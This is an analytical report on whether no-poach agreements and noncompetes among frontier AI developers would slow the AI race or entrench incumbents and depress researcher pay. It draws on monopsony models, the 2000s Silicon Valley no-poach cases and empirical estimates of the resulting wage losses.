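# Hiring Restraints Among Leading AI Developers and the Entrenchment of Incumbents

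## What hiring restraints are and why they bear on AI safety

A hiring restraint is any agreement or contract that limits who may recruit or hire a worker. Some are agreements between employers not to recruit or hire each other's staff, and others are clauses in a worker's own contract. Economists and courts have mostly treated them as a question of wages and competition. They also bear on AI safety because a few frontier developers, companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, compete for a small group of researchers. Many people in the field fear that rivalry among these companies makes a catastrophe more likely. If the companies agreed to stop bidding for one another's researchers, the rivalry might ease, but they would also gain power over their staff. The agreement might also entrench the incumbents, the developers already established when it began, by giving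 them lasting protection from rivals that does not come from better products or research.

### The forms of restraint

The Department of Justice (DOJ) and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforce US competition law, define most types of hiring restraint in their *Antitrust Guidelines for Business Activities Affecting Workers* (2025). They use "no-poach agreement" for any agreement between employers not to hire, solicit or otherwise compete for one another's workers. Some of these agreements are more restrictive than others.

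Under a no-cold-call agreement, a firm may not contact the other firm's employees first, but it may hire those who apply unprompted. Several Silicon Valley companies made such agreements in the 2000s. A no-recruit (or no-solicit) agreement bans any approach, including through a headhunter or a friend on the staff. Some agreements instead require a firm to ask the current employer's permission before trying to hire someone. A no-hire agreement is stricter than all of these because the firm must reject even people who apply unprompted.

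A pay-fixing agreement limits what an employer may offer but not whom it may approach. The firms do not have to agree on an exact figure, because the DOJ and FTC also count agreement on a range, ceiling, benchmark or starting point as wage fixing. Pay-fixing belongs with the other hiring restraints because it, too, prevents a rival from making a better offer.

Employers can also agree that if a worker quits one of them, none of them, including the former employer, will hire that worker. The agencies' definition of a no-poach agreement covers such pacts because it extends to "current, former, or potential workers".

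All these pacts bind only employers. The researchers don't sign them and may never learn that they exist. The agencies treat even an informal or unspoken understanding as an agreement, and hold that it can be illegal even if the firms never carry it out.

A noncompete, by contrast, is a clause in a worker's contract that bars them from joining or founding a competing firm for a period after leaving. One employer can impose it without any rival's cooperation. American Compass' *Ban Noncompete Agreements Nationwide* (2026) cites estimates that between one in five and one in two American workers have signed one. State rules range from banning noncompetes outright to generally allowing them. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, has refused to enforce them for more than a century. The FTC tried to ban most noncompetes nationwide in April 2024, but a federal court in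 Texas set the rule aside before it took effect. British courts enforce reasonable noncompetes, and Google DeepMind, Google's main AI research arm, is based in London. Former employees told Business Insider, according to TechSpot, that DeepMind often holds people on projects such as its Gemini models to six-month noncompetes and senior researchers to a year, some of them on full pay. Fees for leaving and secrecy agreements so broad that they cover anything "usable in" an industry can have much the same effect.

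Suppose developers A and B adopt a restraint, and a researcher at A is thinking of moving to B or to a start-up that has not adopted it.

| Restraint | Who makes the promise | Moving to developer B | Moving to the start-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cold-calling | A and B | Open if the researcher applies first | Open |
| No recruiting | A and B | Open if the researcher applies without any approach from B | Open |
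| No hiring | A and B | Closed | Open |
| Fixed pay | A and B | Open, at no more than the agreed pay | Open at any pay |
| No rehiring of leavers | A and B | Closed | Open, but with no way back to A or B |
| Noncompete | The researcher | Closed for the period | Closed for the period, if the start-up competes with A |

A no-hire pact between A and B does not directly affect the start-up and may even help it, since the start-up no longer has to outbid B. A ban on rehiring leavers affects the start-up indirectly, because most young companies fail and a researcher who could never return to a frontier developer would want much more to take the risk. A noncompete affects it directly. DOJ and FTC warn that noncompetes can keep new firms from hiring enough workers to enter a market, and can stop would-be competitors from forming at all. So "the developers agree to stop poaching" could describe arrangements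 with nearly opposite effects on newcomers.

### The market for researchers in 2026

There are few employers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and some well-funded start-ups in the United States, and ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and a group of younger companies in China. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*, from the summer of 2026, describes the field as a single ecosystem in which the companies invest in one another, buy one another's services and hire from the same small pool.

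Few salaried jobs pay as much as the top ones in AI. *Employment Negotiations*, from the Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School, recounts that Meta reportedly offered OpenAI staff packages worth up to $300 million over four years in 2025, though Meta called the reports exaggerated. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) likewise puts packages for the most elite in the hundreds of millions. Very few people receive offers that large, but some top researchers at OpenAI could earn more than $10 million a year in 2025, according to *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025). In China, an ordinary model researcher now regards two million yuan a year (a little under $300,000) as the baseline, up from one million a year earlier, according to *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, a 2026 article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. A headhunter quoted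 in the article reckons that only about 200 people in the country could lead the large-scale training of a new model.

Senior researchers frequently leave leading AI developers. Within one week in June 2026, Google lost Noam Shazeer, who co-led Gemini, to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic, according to Southern's *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic* (2026). In August, Jeff Dean, who had been at Google since 1999, left to found a start-up with several other leading researchers. The parting seems to have been friendly, since Google's parent company invested in the new firm, according to The Week's *Google* (2026). OpenAI lost researchers too. The physicist Xi Yin announced his departure in early November, about five months after news of his hiring. Three weeks later, Ruochen Wang, who had led work on ChatGPT's voice feature, was reported to have returned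 to China. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 covered both cases in *华人研究员接连离职、GPT-6.2口碑失守* (2026).

Axios notes that these departures interrupt projects and leave companies repeatedly paying to recruit or keep the same small group of people. Frontier developers therefore have a commercial reason to want a hiring restraint, whatever they believe about safety, which matters when someone argues for one on safety grounds.

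### The safety argument

No one appears to have proposed that frontier developers stop hiring from one another to make AI safer. In 2026, people in the industry called for restraints on development itself. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes executives and researchers urging governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose them. Lawfare examines how competition law would treat a coordinated pause, in which developers agree to temporarily stop building and releasing models.

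The proposals closest to a safety-based hiring restraint come from writing on espionage. *Lock Down the Labs*, a 2024 essay in *Situational Awareness* by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, calls for "substantially reduced freedoms to leave" for research staff, along with security clearances and constant monitoring, to keep China from obtaining American methods. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) list limits on researchers' travel and communication among the measures that the strictest levels of protection might need, without recommending that any company adopt them. Neither work proposes an agreement between employers.

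The safety argument is therefore a reconstruction. It joins claims that different people have made for other purposes, and it runs as follows:

1. Competition for researchers feeds race dynamics, the pressure on rival developers to move faster or take less care than each would if the others slowed down too.
2. A joint hiring restraint would leave fewer, stronger frontier developers.
3. Fewer developers would race less.
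4. The gain in safety outweighs the harm that the restraint does.

The best support for premise 1 is that researchers take know-how with them when they change employers. Much of what a developer knows about training models, such as how to mix the data or which approaches have already failed, is in its researchers' heads. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe such insights as compact and easy to transfer, and report that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. On that trend, a recruit who brought a rival eight months of progress it lacked would help it as much as doubling its computing power. 华尔街见闻 reports that ByteDance hired Zhou Chang from Alibaba in 2024, that he quickly helped it advance its models that handle images and video, and that its successful Seedance model later built on those advances.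 The article draws on recruiters and industry insiders, who have some interest in talking up what a star hire can do, but its account fits what RAND says about how insights spread.

If know-how leaks this quickly, no developer can count on staying ahead, and a developer without a lead has no time to spare for caution. Situational Awareness argues that a lead of one or two years gives a reasonable margin to get safety right, while a lead of one or two months gives none. Aschenbrenner is writing about the United States and China, but the reasoning would apply to a lead over any rival.

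Competition for researchers can also reward the more careful employer, if researchers care about safety and can leave. People who worried about OpenAI's safeguards left to found Anthropic, and the safety researcher Jan Leike later moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, complaining that OpenAI put "shiny products" first. An OpenAI investor told Curi that AI chief executives must put safety first if they want to keep their best researchers. Premise 1 holds only if the leaking of know-how matters more than this incentive to be careful, and nobody seems to have measured either.

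Premise 2 depends on which restraint the developers choose. A pact that covers only hiring among incumbents leaves newcomers free to recruit from all of them, and could increase the number of frontier developers. To reduce that number, the pact would have to include noncompetes, a ban on rehiring people who leave, or something else that makes it hard to staff a new company. It would also have to prevent spinouts, which are companies founded by people who left an established one. Anthropic is the best-known example. The claim that incumbents would become stronger is also doubtful, because an incumbent that keeps its own researchers loses the chance to hire anyone else's.

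Premise 3 has the most familiar reasoning behind it. In an early statement on cooperation between developers, OpenAI observed that companies building similar products can feel pressure to rush them to market with less safety work. By July 2026, experts were telling Fortune (2026) that no single company could credibly slow down, because less cautious rivals would gain ground. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by pressing on, whatever the others do, although all would prefer that everyone stopped. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the term to the developers and adds that American companies and officials fear losing the lead to China. This reasoning explains why rivals rush, but it does not show that three rivals rush less than six, and a pact among American companies would leave Chinese competition in place.

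Premise 4 concerns how to weigh the result. The essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* gives the basic reason to value a slower pace: safety work takes time, and if developers at any stage lack the time to make sure the next generation of systems is safe, they may cause humanity's destruction. Even a small reduction in that risk could outweigh large losses of pay. But the comparison is this easy only if the harms of a restraint are all ordinary economic ones.

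### The opposing argument

Opponents of hiring restraints can argue that a joint restraint lowers researchers' pay by removing rival offers, blocks the entry of new developers, and protects companies that nobody can check. Premise 2 describes the same blocked entry, but opponents count it as a harm because customers have fewer suppliers to choose from and a more careful newcomer is less likely to displace a careless incumbent. The lack of any check affects safety directly, because a developer that is secure against competitors and its own staff has less reason to listen when someone says that a system is dangerous.

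Researchers already exert that kind of pressure. Curi describes a small group whose scarcity gives them "enormous leverage over their employers". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a planned $25 million donation to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised, and employees say they helped to move the company from resisting regulation towards supporting it. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and publicly attacked the company's safety practices, and several colleagues who stayed endorsed the concerns. It is unclear how much the researchers contributed to the change in company policy. Curi also reports that executives were adapting to a political backlash, and that OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Still, speaking up is less risky for an employee who can quickly get an equally good job elsewhere, and a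 hiring restraint would remove that option.

Both arguments expect a restraint to reduce the number of developers, but they disagree about whether having fewer developers is safer. Researchers would lose pay and bargaining power even under a no-hire pact that had no effect on newcomers. If premise 2 is false, researchers would suffer these losses without the promised gain in safety.

The rest of this report is about what would happen if the developers made such a pact and kept it. In practice they might not, since each member would gain by quietly hiring a rival's best people, and a court might strike the pact down. But the disagreement is over the effects of a working pact, and one that collapsed at once would do little good or harm.

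## How a joint hiring restraint gives employers power over pay

A hiring restraint can lower researchers' pay even if the employers never discuss pay. Employers pay well partly because their staff might otherwise leave, and a restraint makes leaving harder. This gives employers monopsony power, the ability to pay workers less than they contribute without losing most of them. Caldwell, Dube and Naidu (2026) point out in *Monopsony Makes it Big* that firms can have this power even in a market with many employers, and that a very large firm may have little of it if its workers see other jobs as close substitutes.

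### The pay rule

Suppose a developer employs 100 researchers at $1 million a year each and wants one more. Everyone willing to work there for $1 million already does, so it must offer slightly more, and because it pays all its researchers the same rate, the existing 100 get the raise too. The size of the raise depends on the labour supply elasticity, the percentage change in a firm's workforce when it alone changes pay by one percent. If the elasticity is 4, adding one researcher, a 1% increase in the workforce, takes a 0.25% raise. That is $2,500 for each existing researcher, or $250,000 in total. The new researcher therefore costs the developer about $1.25 million but receives only about $1 million.

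The developer keeps hiring until the last recruit adds just $1.25 million to its revenue. At that point pay is 1/1.25, or 80%, of the contribution. In general, one more worker costs pay × (1 + 1/e). Setting this equal to the contribution gives the rule:

pay = contribution × e / (1 + e)

If e is 2, the extra raises come to $500,000, the recruit costs $1.5 million, and pay is 67% of the worker's contribution. If all staff would leave at the slightest pay cut, e is infinite and pay equals the full contribution, as in the textbook competitive market.

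A pact lowers e by reducing the number of places workers can go. Caldwell and colleagues write e as a sum, with a term for workers who would move to or from each rival employer, a part for people who would enter or leave the market, and a part for workers who would have overlooked the firm but can notice it when it pays more. For people who already work at a member of a no-hire pact, the pact removes the terms for the other members. The sum may fall by less than those terms, because some researchers who would have gone to another member will go to their next choice instead.

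The simplest case has two developers of equal size, and researchers don't mind which they work for. Suppose a 1% raise at both would bring 2% more researchers into the field from universities and other industries. In the standard Cournot model of competition among a few firms, each firm's e is this market-wide elasticity of 2 divided by the firm's share of employment. Each developer has half the market, so its e is 4 and it pays researchers 80% of what they contribute. If the two act as a single employer, e drops to 2 and pay drops to 67% of contribution. A researcher who adds $1 million a year would then earn about $667,000 instead of $800,000.

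"Acting as a single employer" describes a pay-fixing agreement better than a no-hire pact. Under a no-hire pact, the two developers would still compete to hire new graduates and people at other companies. The pact would hurt researchers already working at either developer, so the developers might keep starting salaries high but give smaller raises.

Experimental evidence suggests that a single rival can matter this much. In work that Caldwell and colleagues review, Uber offered some drivers 10% to 50% more per trip for a week. Drivers who could also work for Lyft responded significantly more strongly than those who could not.

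### How much power employers usually have

*Monopsony in Labor Markets* (Sokolova and Sorensen, 2020) collected 1,320 estimates of e from 53 studies. The estimates vary widely with the method. Direct estimates, which mostly measure how a firm's workforce, or its rate of hiring or quitting, responds to pay, have a median of 1.4. By the pay rule, that means workers receive 58% of what they add. Other studies measure how pay changes as the workforce grows. Their median implies an e of about 14, which puts pay only 7% below what workers add. *Integrated analysis of informality, minimum wage, and monopsony power* (Fernández Salguero, 2025) reports that the same meta-analysis arrives at an e of about 7.1 when it follows best research practice, which puts pay about 12% below what workers add.

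The difference between 42% and 12% matters a great deal for predicting the effect of a pact, and there are several explanations for it. A firm whose sales jump may expand by advertising jobs, using headhunters or improving conditions. Its workforce then grows while its pay hardly moves, so the backwards calculation makes workers look more responsive to pay than they are. Firms may also have power that they can't fully use, because minimum wages, union contracts or ideas of fairness hold pay up. The time span also matters, because people take time to move. Caldwell and colleagues cite a study in which e was between 1 and 2 in the short run but between 4 and 6 in the long run.

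Correcting for publication bias, which often explains disagreements of this kind, would widen the gap here. Researchers tend to discard negative estimates of e because such estimates make no sense in theory, and that pushes the average direct estimate up.

The newer review by Caldwell and colleagues covers 73 studies and finds a median e of 1.9, with half the estimates between 1.2 and 3.7. *Monopsony Power in the Labor Market* (Azar and Marinescu, 2024) puts typical markdowns between 15% and 50%, measured as the rise in pay that would follow if employers lost their power. That range corresponds to pay of 67% to 87% of the contribution. The long-run response is the relevant one for a pact meant to last for years, and it supports the milder estimates. Nobody seems to have estimated e for AI researchers.

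### When outside offers are rare

The pay rule assumes that workers can compare all their options at any moment, but in practice a better offer has to arrive first. In models of "dynamic monopsony", the employer's power comes from this delay. Even if all jobs are equally pleasant, a firm that underpays loses people only as quickly as other firms' offers reach them. If most offers to employed researchers begin with a recruiter's call, a no-cold-call agreement prevents most of those offers, which helps explain how it could hold down pay even though everyone is still free to apply elsewhere.

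Gottfries and Jarosch (2023), in *Dynamic Monopsony with Granular Firms*, which they revised in November 2025, model a market with a few large employers. Each firm posts offers at various levels of pay, and workers who already have a job take any better offer that reaches them. Every new hire costs the firm money, mainly for training, so a firm that pays more saves on replacing people who quit. In equilibrium the offers spread evenly between the lowest pay that an unemployed person would accept and a maximum, and the distance between the two is:

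highest pay − lowest pay = (M − 1) × s × ψ × c

Here M is the number of employers, ψ (psi) is the rate at which each firm's offers reach the unemployed, s is how often offers reach employed workers relative to the unemployed, and c is the cost of a new hire. Firms bid pay up further when they have more rivals, when offers are more frequent, or when replacing a worker is expensive.

Suppose K of the firms use noncompetes. Rivals can't poach their workers, so these firms offer only enough to make the job acceptable. The remaining firms need to outbid only each other, and M − 1 in the formula becomes M − K − 1. With six employers and everything else equal, the range of pay shrinks from five units to two if three firms use noncompetes, and to zero if five do, when all pay falls to the least that workers will accept. The range shrinks in the same way if all the firms block their workers from moving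 to K particular rivals, which is close to what a no-hire pact does.

There is a force in the other direction. Firms that lose fewer people spend less on training, so they want to employ more workers, which pushes pay up. To see which effect is larger, Gottfries and Jarosch fit the model to the US labour market, with ten employers of which two use noncompetes, and calculate what a nationwide ban would do. They then vary the assumptions:

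| Case | Average pay | Pay at firms that used noncompetes | Employment | Welfare, as a share of the wage bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | +0.9% | +2.0% | −1.5% | −0.8% |
| Customers barely react to prices | +2.4% | +3.5% | −0.8% | −1.5% |
| Half of workers have noncompetes | +2.9% | +3.4% | −4.4% | −1.7% |
| Labour is 10% of costs and hard to replace | +2.7% | +3.8% | −0.7% | −1.0% |
| "Tech" sector | +3.3% | +8.2% | −3.7% | −6.7% |

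The baseline gain was much larger, at 4%, in the December 2023 and April 2024 versions of Gottfries and Jarosch's *Dynamic Monopsony with Large Firms and Noncompetes*. The main change since then is in how strongly customers are assumed to respond to prices. A ban makes workers leave more often, which raises training costs. If customers won't pay higher prices, firms hire fewer people instead of passing the cost on, and much of the gain in pay disappears. The 2024 version assumed that a 1% price rise would cut sales by only 0.19%, a figure chosen to match what happened when Oregon banned noncompetes for low-wage workers. The revised paper uses 1.3%. With roughly the old assumption, the revised model gives a 2.4% gain, so this change seems to account for about half the fall. The revised version also cuts the cost of a new hire from two months' pay to one, and assumes that people find and change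 jobs less often, so that noncompetes block fewer moves.

The welfare loss comes from the same training costs. In the model, whatever a firm spends on training a worker is lost when that worker leaves, so a ban that increases job moves by almost a third wastes money even though it raises pay. Gottfries and Jarosch warn that they leave out forces that could shrink or reverse this loss, including the usefulness of a worker's experience to the next employer. This is a serious omission for AI researchers, since rivals want to hire them largely for what they already know.

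The "tech" row is the closest match to the frontier developers. Its assumptions are that three firms in ten use noncompetes, that a new hire costs six months' pay, and that customers respond weakly to prices. The row with a low labour share may also be relevant if computing is most of a developer's budget. The gains in both rows are about three times the baseline or more, but far smaller than the losses in the two-developer example. In that example all the employers acted together, while in the model most of them keep competing.

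In a 2026 follow-up, *Noncompetes and Firm Heterogeneity*, Gottfries and Jarosch find that noncompetes hurt workers most when productive firms with high training costs use them, because those firms earn the most from each worker and so have the most profit to keep. In the 2024 version, they estimated that a ban would raise average pay by 6.9% if the most productive firms used noncompetes, and by 1.1% if the least productive did. Frontier developers are plausibly among the most productive firms.

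Data on individual workers are mixed. *The Impact of Noncompetes on Wages and Job Tenure* (Potter, Kurmann and Hobijn, 2026) followed Americans for four years after they signed a noncompete. Compared with people who didn't sign, signers with little education saw slower pay growth, while those with more education saw faster growth. Perhaps highly educated workers can demand something in return for signing, or employers train them more when they can't leave. But in the model, noncompetes lower pay for signers and non-signers alike, and comparing the two groups would miss that shared loss. AI researchers also have no chance to demand something in return for a no-hire pact, because nobody asks them to sign it.

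### Can people who earn millions be underpaid?

Employers can have power, in the economist's sense, over the pay of even highly paid researchers. Economists measure that power by the markdown, which is the gap between what a worker adds and what the worker earns, as a share of what the worker adds. A researcher who adds $30 million a year and earns $20 million has the same markdown, one third, as a cleaner who adds $45,000 and earns $30,000. Both employers have the same power over pay by this measure, though people may reasonably care much more about the cleaner.

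It is hard to say whether frontier researchers are underpaid today, because nobody can easily measure the value they add. That value could be very large. If a developer spends $10 billion a year on computing, a new method that cuts the bill by 1% saves $100 million in a year, enough to cover a $10 million salary for ten years. But a method like that usually has many contributors, and its value may depend on how soon rivals copy it. Developers bidding with investors' money may also sometimes pay people more than they turn out to add.

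The enormous offers of the past two years suggest that competition for the best-known researchers is working and that their e is high. A pact could therefore reduce their pay by more. If e fell from 10 to 2, pay would drop from 91% of a researcher's contribution to 67%. Less famous researchers may be less mobile. Caldwell and colleagues judge that employers' power probably comes mainly from differences between jobs that workers care about, and jobs at frontier developers differ in colleagues, computing resources and attitudes to safety. A researcher who would consider only two of the companies would lose their only alternative if those two made a pact.

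The pay rule fits top researchers less well, because it assumes that a firm pays everyone in a job the same rate, and top researchers negotiate individually. Their pay can be anywhere between their outside option (the best alternative they have if talks fail) and their full contribution, and e no longer predicts where. A pact hurts them by making their outside option worse, so the economist Matthew Gibson's estimate of the pay lost under the Silicon Valley pacts of the 2000s is relevant here.

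Some of this power would exist without any agreement, because there are few frontier developers. Suppose there are five of equal size and the market-wide elasticity is 1. In the Cournot model, each developer faces an e of 5 and pays researchers 83% of their contribution. If all five set pay together, e falls to 1 and pay falls to 50% of contribution. In this example, having few employers costs researchers 17% of their contribution, and the agreement costs them another 33%.

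In theory, firms in a small market might hold back from bidding even without an agreement, because each expects the others to match its bids. The evidence for this is mixed. Caldwell and colleagues describe a study of an online hiring platform for tech workers that found no sign of such holding back. If frontier developers behave like the firms on that platform, a pact would give them power over pay they do not already have.

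The employers' power over pay also depends on which firms stay out of the agreement. Gottfries and Jarosch (2025), in *Wage Fixing*, model a group of employers that agree on a maximum wage. Pay falls at the members and also at other firms, which face less competition for workers, but the members can't cut pay too far because those firms still compete with them. ProMarket, a website on competition policy, illustrates the model with American poultry processors, which the Department of Justice accused of conspiring over pay for two decades. Those firms controlled more than 90% of the relevant labour market. A pact between two or three AI developers would cover much less, unless it also kept new companies from starting. The model also suggests that such agreements are more stable when workers are plentiful, so a pact covering top AI researchers, who are scarce, may be less stable.

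Developers that joined a pact for safety reasons might sincerely not intend to cut pay, since lower pay could reduce effort and push people towards firms outside the pact. But later managers could still use the power over pay that the pact created. Caldwell and colleagues cite research finding that when companies brought in managers with business degrees, wages fell and profits rose, with no change in productivity. They interpret this as managers using power over pay that the companies already had.

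### The defence based on teamwork

The best economic defence of no-poach agreements is that some markets don't work without them, even though they hold down pay. In the standard theory, firms and workers can reach a stable arrangement, in which no firm and group of workers would both gain by breaking away together. But the proof requires that workers can substitute for one another and don't care who their colleagues are, and neither is true of a team that trains a large AI model.

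*Self-Enforced Job Matching* (Liu, Wang and Zhang, 2023) gives an example with three workers and two firms. Each firm has two positions and earns $6 if it fills both, but nothing otherwise. With three workers, at most one firm can fill both positions, and it can pay at most one of its workers more than $3 without losing money. At least one worker on its team therefore earns $3 or less, and the worker left out earns nothing if unemployed. The other firm can always hire these two by offering each of them more, and still make a profit. The first firm is then short of workers and can do the same in return, so no set of wages ends the poaching.

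A no-poach agreement can end it if the firms expect to keep meeting in the same market. In the example, a weighted coin toss decides which firm hires in each period. The winner hires two workers at a wage of zero, and the loser doesn't try to poach them. A firm that poaches anyway must shut down for four periods while its rival hires, and afterwards gets the worse odds. If both firms care enough about future profits, neither breaks the agreement. Liu and colleagues prove that patient firms can always reach some stable arrangement of this kind, however strongly workers depend on one another. They conclude that banning no-poach agreements could make some markets fail.

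Training a large model takes a team months, and losing two or three central people halfway through could waste much of the work. That risk is a real argument for a pact among AI developers. Customers and the public might share this concern, unlike the developers' interest in saving on pay.

But the result shows only that stability is possible, and some features of the example do not carry over well. Its workers stay for one period, like interns, so the pact cannot damage their careers as it could damage researchers' careers. The agreement also holds because each firm expects future profits from cheap labour, so pay has to stay below the value workers add. One firm is always idle, and although this arrangement is stable, it does not help a worker who would have been more useful at that firm.

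Evidence on noncompetes suggests that moves between firms often put people where they are more useful. *Worker Heterogeneity and the Effect of Non-Competes on Firm Performance* (He and Wintoki, 2026) studied US states that made noncompetes harder to enforce. Firms that relied heavily on knowledge workers became more productive and profitable relative to other firms. The gains went mainly to those that were already the most productive, and the more productive inventors moved towards them. These findings count against both the welfare loss in Gottfries and Jarosch's model and the teamwork defence. But they are averages over many industries, so they can't rule out that a few closely knit teams suffer badly when another firm poaches their members.

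For those teams, a permanent no-hire pact is much broader than the problem requires. A contract lasting until a training run ends would also keep the team together for the months that matter, and rivals could still bid for its members afterwards.

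## What researchers lose in bargaining

Top researchers negotiate individually, so how much they would lose from a pact depends mainly on how much it weakens their outside option. A researcher with an offer almost as good as their present job can ask to be paid nearly the full value of their work. Without that offer, they have to settle for less, even if they never meant to leave.

### How a missing bidder changes the result

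Suppose a researcher adds $3 million a year at developer A. Developer B would gain $2.6 million by hiring them, so it would bid up to that amount. The best job outside the two developers pays $1 million.

While B is free to bid, the researcher can get $2.6 million by leaving. Staying at A creates a surplus of $0.4 million, the difference between what the researcher adds there and what they could earn elsewhere. If A and the researcher split the surplus equally, the researcher earns $2.8 million.

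Now A and B agree not to hire from each other. The outside option drops to $1 million, the surplus grows to $2 million, and an equal split gives the researcher $2 million. They lose $800,000 a year, although they would have stayed at A in either case and their work is the same. In general:

pay = outside option + share × (contribution − outside option)

Here "share" is the researcher's part of the surplus. The loss from a pact is therefore (1 − share) times the fall in the outside option. A researcher who usually gets three quarters of the surplus loses $400,000. One whose employer only matches outside offers has a share of zero and loses the full $1.6 million.

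The loss also depends on who is still bidding. If a third developer, C, stays out of the pact and would pay $2.4 million, the researcher's pay falls only to $2.7 million. If C then joins, pay falls by another $700,000. A pact that leaves out one serious bidder may reduce pay only a little, and most of the loss comes when the last bidder joins.

In practice, A doesn't know what B would pay until B makes an offer, and B may not make one unless its recruiters are looking. In a December 2010 press release, *Justice Department Requires Lucasfilm to Stop Entering into Anticompetitive Employee Solicitation Agreements*, the Department of Justice explained that savvy employees can use recruiters' calls to "extract multiple rounds of bidding". A ban on such calls prevents the first round and therefore the later ones.

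### The Silicon Valley agreements

The best evidence on how much this matters comes from a group of agreements among technology companies. The earliest dates from 1986, when George Lucas sold Lucasfilm's computer graphics division to Steve Jobs, who renamed it Pixar. Conversable Economist's *The Silicon Valley No-Poach Conspiracy* (2025), which summarises research by Eric Posner and Ruth Zheng, reports that Lucas and Pixar's president, Ed Catmull, agreed that neither company would cold-call the other's staff or enter a bidding war, and that each would notify the other before making an offer to someone who applied. An animator could still move between the two companies, but could not use one's offer to raise the other's.

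Such pacts became common in 2005. That February, Jobs, by then running Apple, asked Google's co-founder Sergey Brin to stop recruiting Apple's employees. Within two weeks the companies had an agreement, with the Silicon Valley executive Bill Campbell as go-between. In *Collusion through Common Leadership*, Herrera-Caicedo, Jeffers and Prager (2025) reconstruct these events from court evidence and count 65 firms that eventually joined at least one pact. Posner and Zheng put the number at more than 40.

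There was no single cartel with one set of rules. Each pact joined two firms, and the terms varied. The Department of Justice challenged seven of them:

| Firms | In place by | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Lucasfilm and Pixar | 1986 | No cold calls, notice of offers, no raising of a first offer |
| Apple and Google | Early 2005 | No cold calls |
| Apple and Adobe | May 2005 | No cold calls |
| eBay and Intuit | 2006 | No recruiting by either, and eBay also rejected Intuit staff who applied |
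| Apple and Pixar | April 2007 | No cold calls |
| Google and Intuit | June 2007 | Google did not cold-call Intuit's staff |
| Google and Intel | September 2007 | No cold calls |

In a September 2010 press release, the Department of Justice noted that the pacts it was challenging had no limit by place, job, product or time. The agreement between Apple and Google therefore covered accountants as well as engineers. The department's *Justice Department Requires eBay to End Anticompetitive “No Poach” Hiring Agreements* describes the strictest pact, which was between eBay and Intuit.

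Enforcement took little effort. Recruiting departments kept lists of companies whose staff they could not call, and if a recruiter broke this rule, one chief executive complained to another. Gibson (2021), in *Policy Brief*, quotes an exchange in which Jobs objected to a Google recruiter's approach to an Apple employee. Google's chief executive, Eric Schmidt, apologised and promised that the recruiter would be "terminated within the hour", and Jobs replied with a smiley face.

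Personal ties among executives helped firms form these pacts. Herrera-Caicedo and colleagues find that once two of the firms began to share a director or senior executive, the probability that they had a pact rose by 11 percentage points, from a base of 1.2%. Apple had pacts with Nike and the clothing retailer J. Crew, which shared leaders with it but hardly competed with it for staff. Some firms may have appointed a shared leader because they already planned to collude, though the delay of about two years before the effect peaked makes that less likely. A pact among frontier developers might need equally little organization, since a handful of executives could make and enforce it by email.

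The Department of Justice began investigating in early 2009 after a whistleblower's report, and the press revealed the inquiry that June. In September 2010 the department sued Adobe, Apple, Google, Intel, Intuit and Pixar, and settled with them the same day. It settled with Lucasfilm that December. It sued eBay in November 2012, and eBay tried to have the case dismissed before settling in 2014. The companies promised that for five years they would not make agreements to avoid competing for each other's employees. They paid their employees nothing under these settlements, and the department did not prosecute any executive.

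Compensation came from a class action that a former Lucasfilm engineer began in May 2011. Intuit, Lucasfilm and Pixar settled for $20 million. Adobe, Apple, Google and Intel agreed to pay $324.5 million shortly before trial, but Judge Lucy Koh rejected the sum as too low given the strength of the evidence, according to Bloomberg Law's *Apple, Google to Pay $415 Million in No-Poach Case* (2015). In September 2015 she approved a $415 million settlement, which brought the total to $435 million. According to Fortune (2015), the class had 64,466 members, so the average was about $6,700 each before legal fees.

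### What the agreements cost workers

Gibson (2024), in *Employer Market Power in Silicon Valley*, estimates that the pacts lowered salaries at the colluding firms by 5.6%. The study uses salaries that employees reported on Glassdoor. It compares eight colluding firms with other technology and film companies, before and after the federal inquiry ended the pacts, and adjusts for differences between jobs.

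The data begin in 2007, when the pacts were already in force, so Gibson can't observe pay before they started and instead measures how it recovered after they ended. In the 2021 version of the study, which put the pay loss at about 5%, the loss began to shrink after 2009 but did not disappear until about 2012. Workers thus kept losing money for about two years after the companies were free to compete, perhaps because people renegotiate or change jobs only occasionally.

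Stock bonuses fell too, by around 40% in the 2021 version, but far fewer people reported them, so the figure is less reliable. Employees rated their pay and career opportunities lower. Their ratings of senior management hardly changed, which fits the idea that most of them did not know about the pacts.

The Upjohn Institute's *Tech industry 'no-poach' agreements hurt worker pay and satisfaction* puts the total loss at $3.1 billion or more, based on Gibson's later work, or about $28,000 per affected worker over five years. The settlements came to 14% of the total loss. This comparison is a little unfair to the companies because the loss estimate covers about 109,000 workers and the final class was smaller. But the estimate counts only salaries, not lost stock or the time people spent looking for better jobs.

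Another reason to think 5.6% is too low is the comparison group. In the 2021 version, Microsoft is one of the three most common firms in that group, but Posner and Zheng list it among the companies that had pacts. If Microsoft's pay was also depressed, Gibson partly compared colluding firms with another colluding firm. Pay at companies with no pacts may have suffered as well, because they faced weaker competition for staff. The estimate could also be too high if Apple and Google did unusually well after 2009 for unrelated reasons, since some of the recovery in pay would then have happened anyway.

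The study doesn't establish how much a pact would cost frontier researchers. Its estimate is an average for more than 100,000 people with a mean salary of about $93,000. There may be only a few thousand frontier researchers, and their pay varies enormously and comes largely as stock. If the same percentage applied to a $10 million package, the loss would be $560,000 a year, but there are reasons to expect the percentage to differ.

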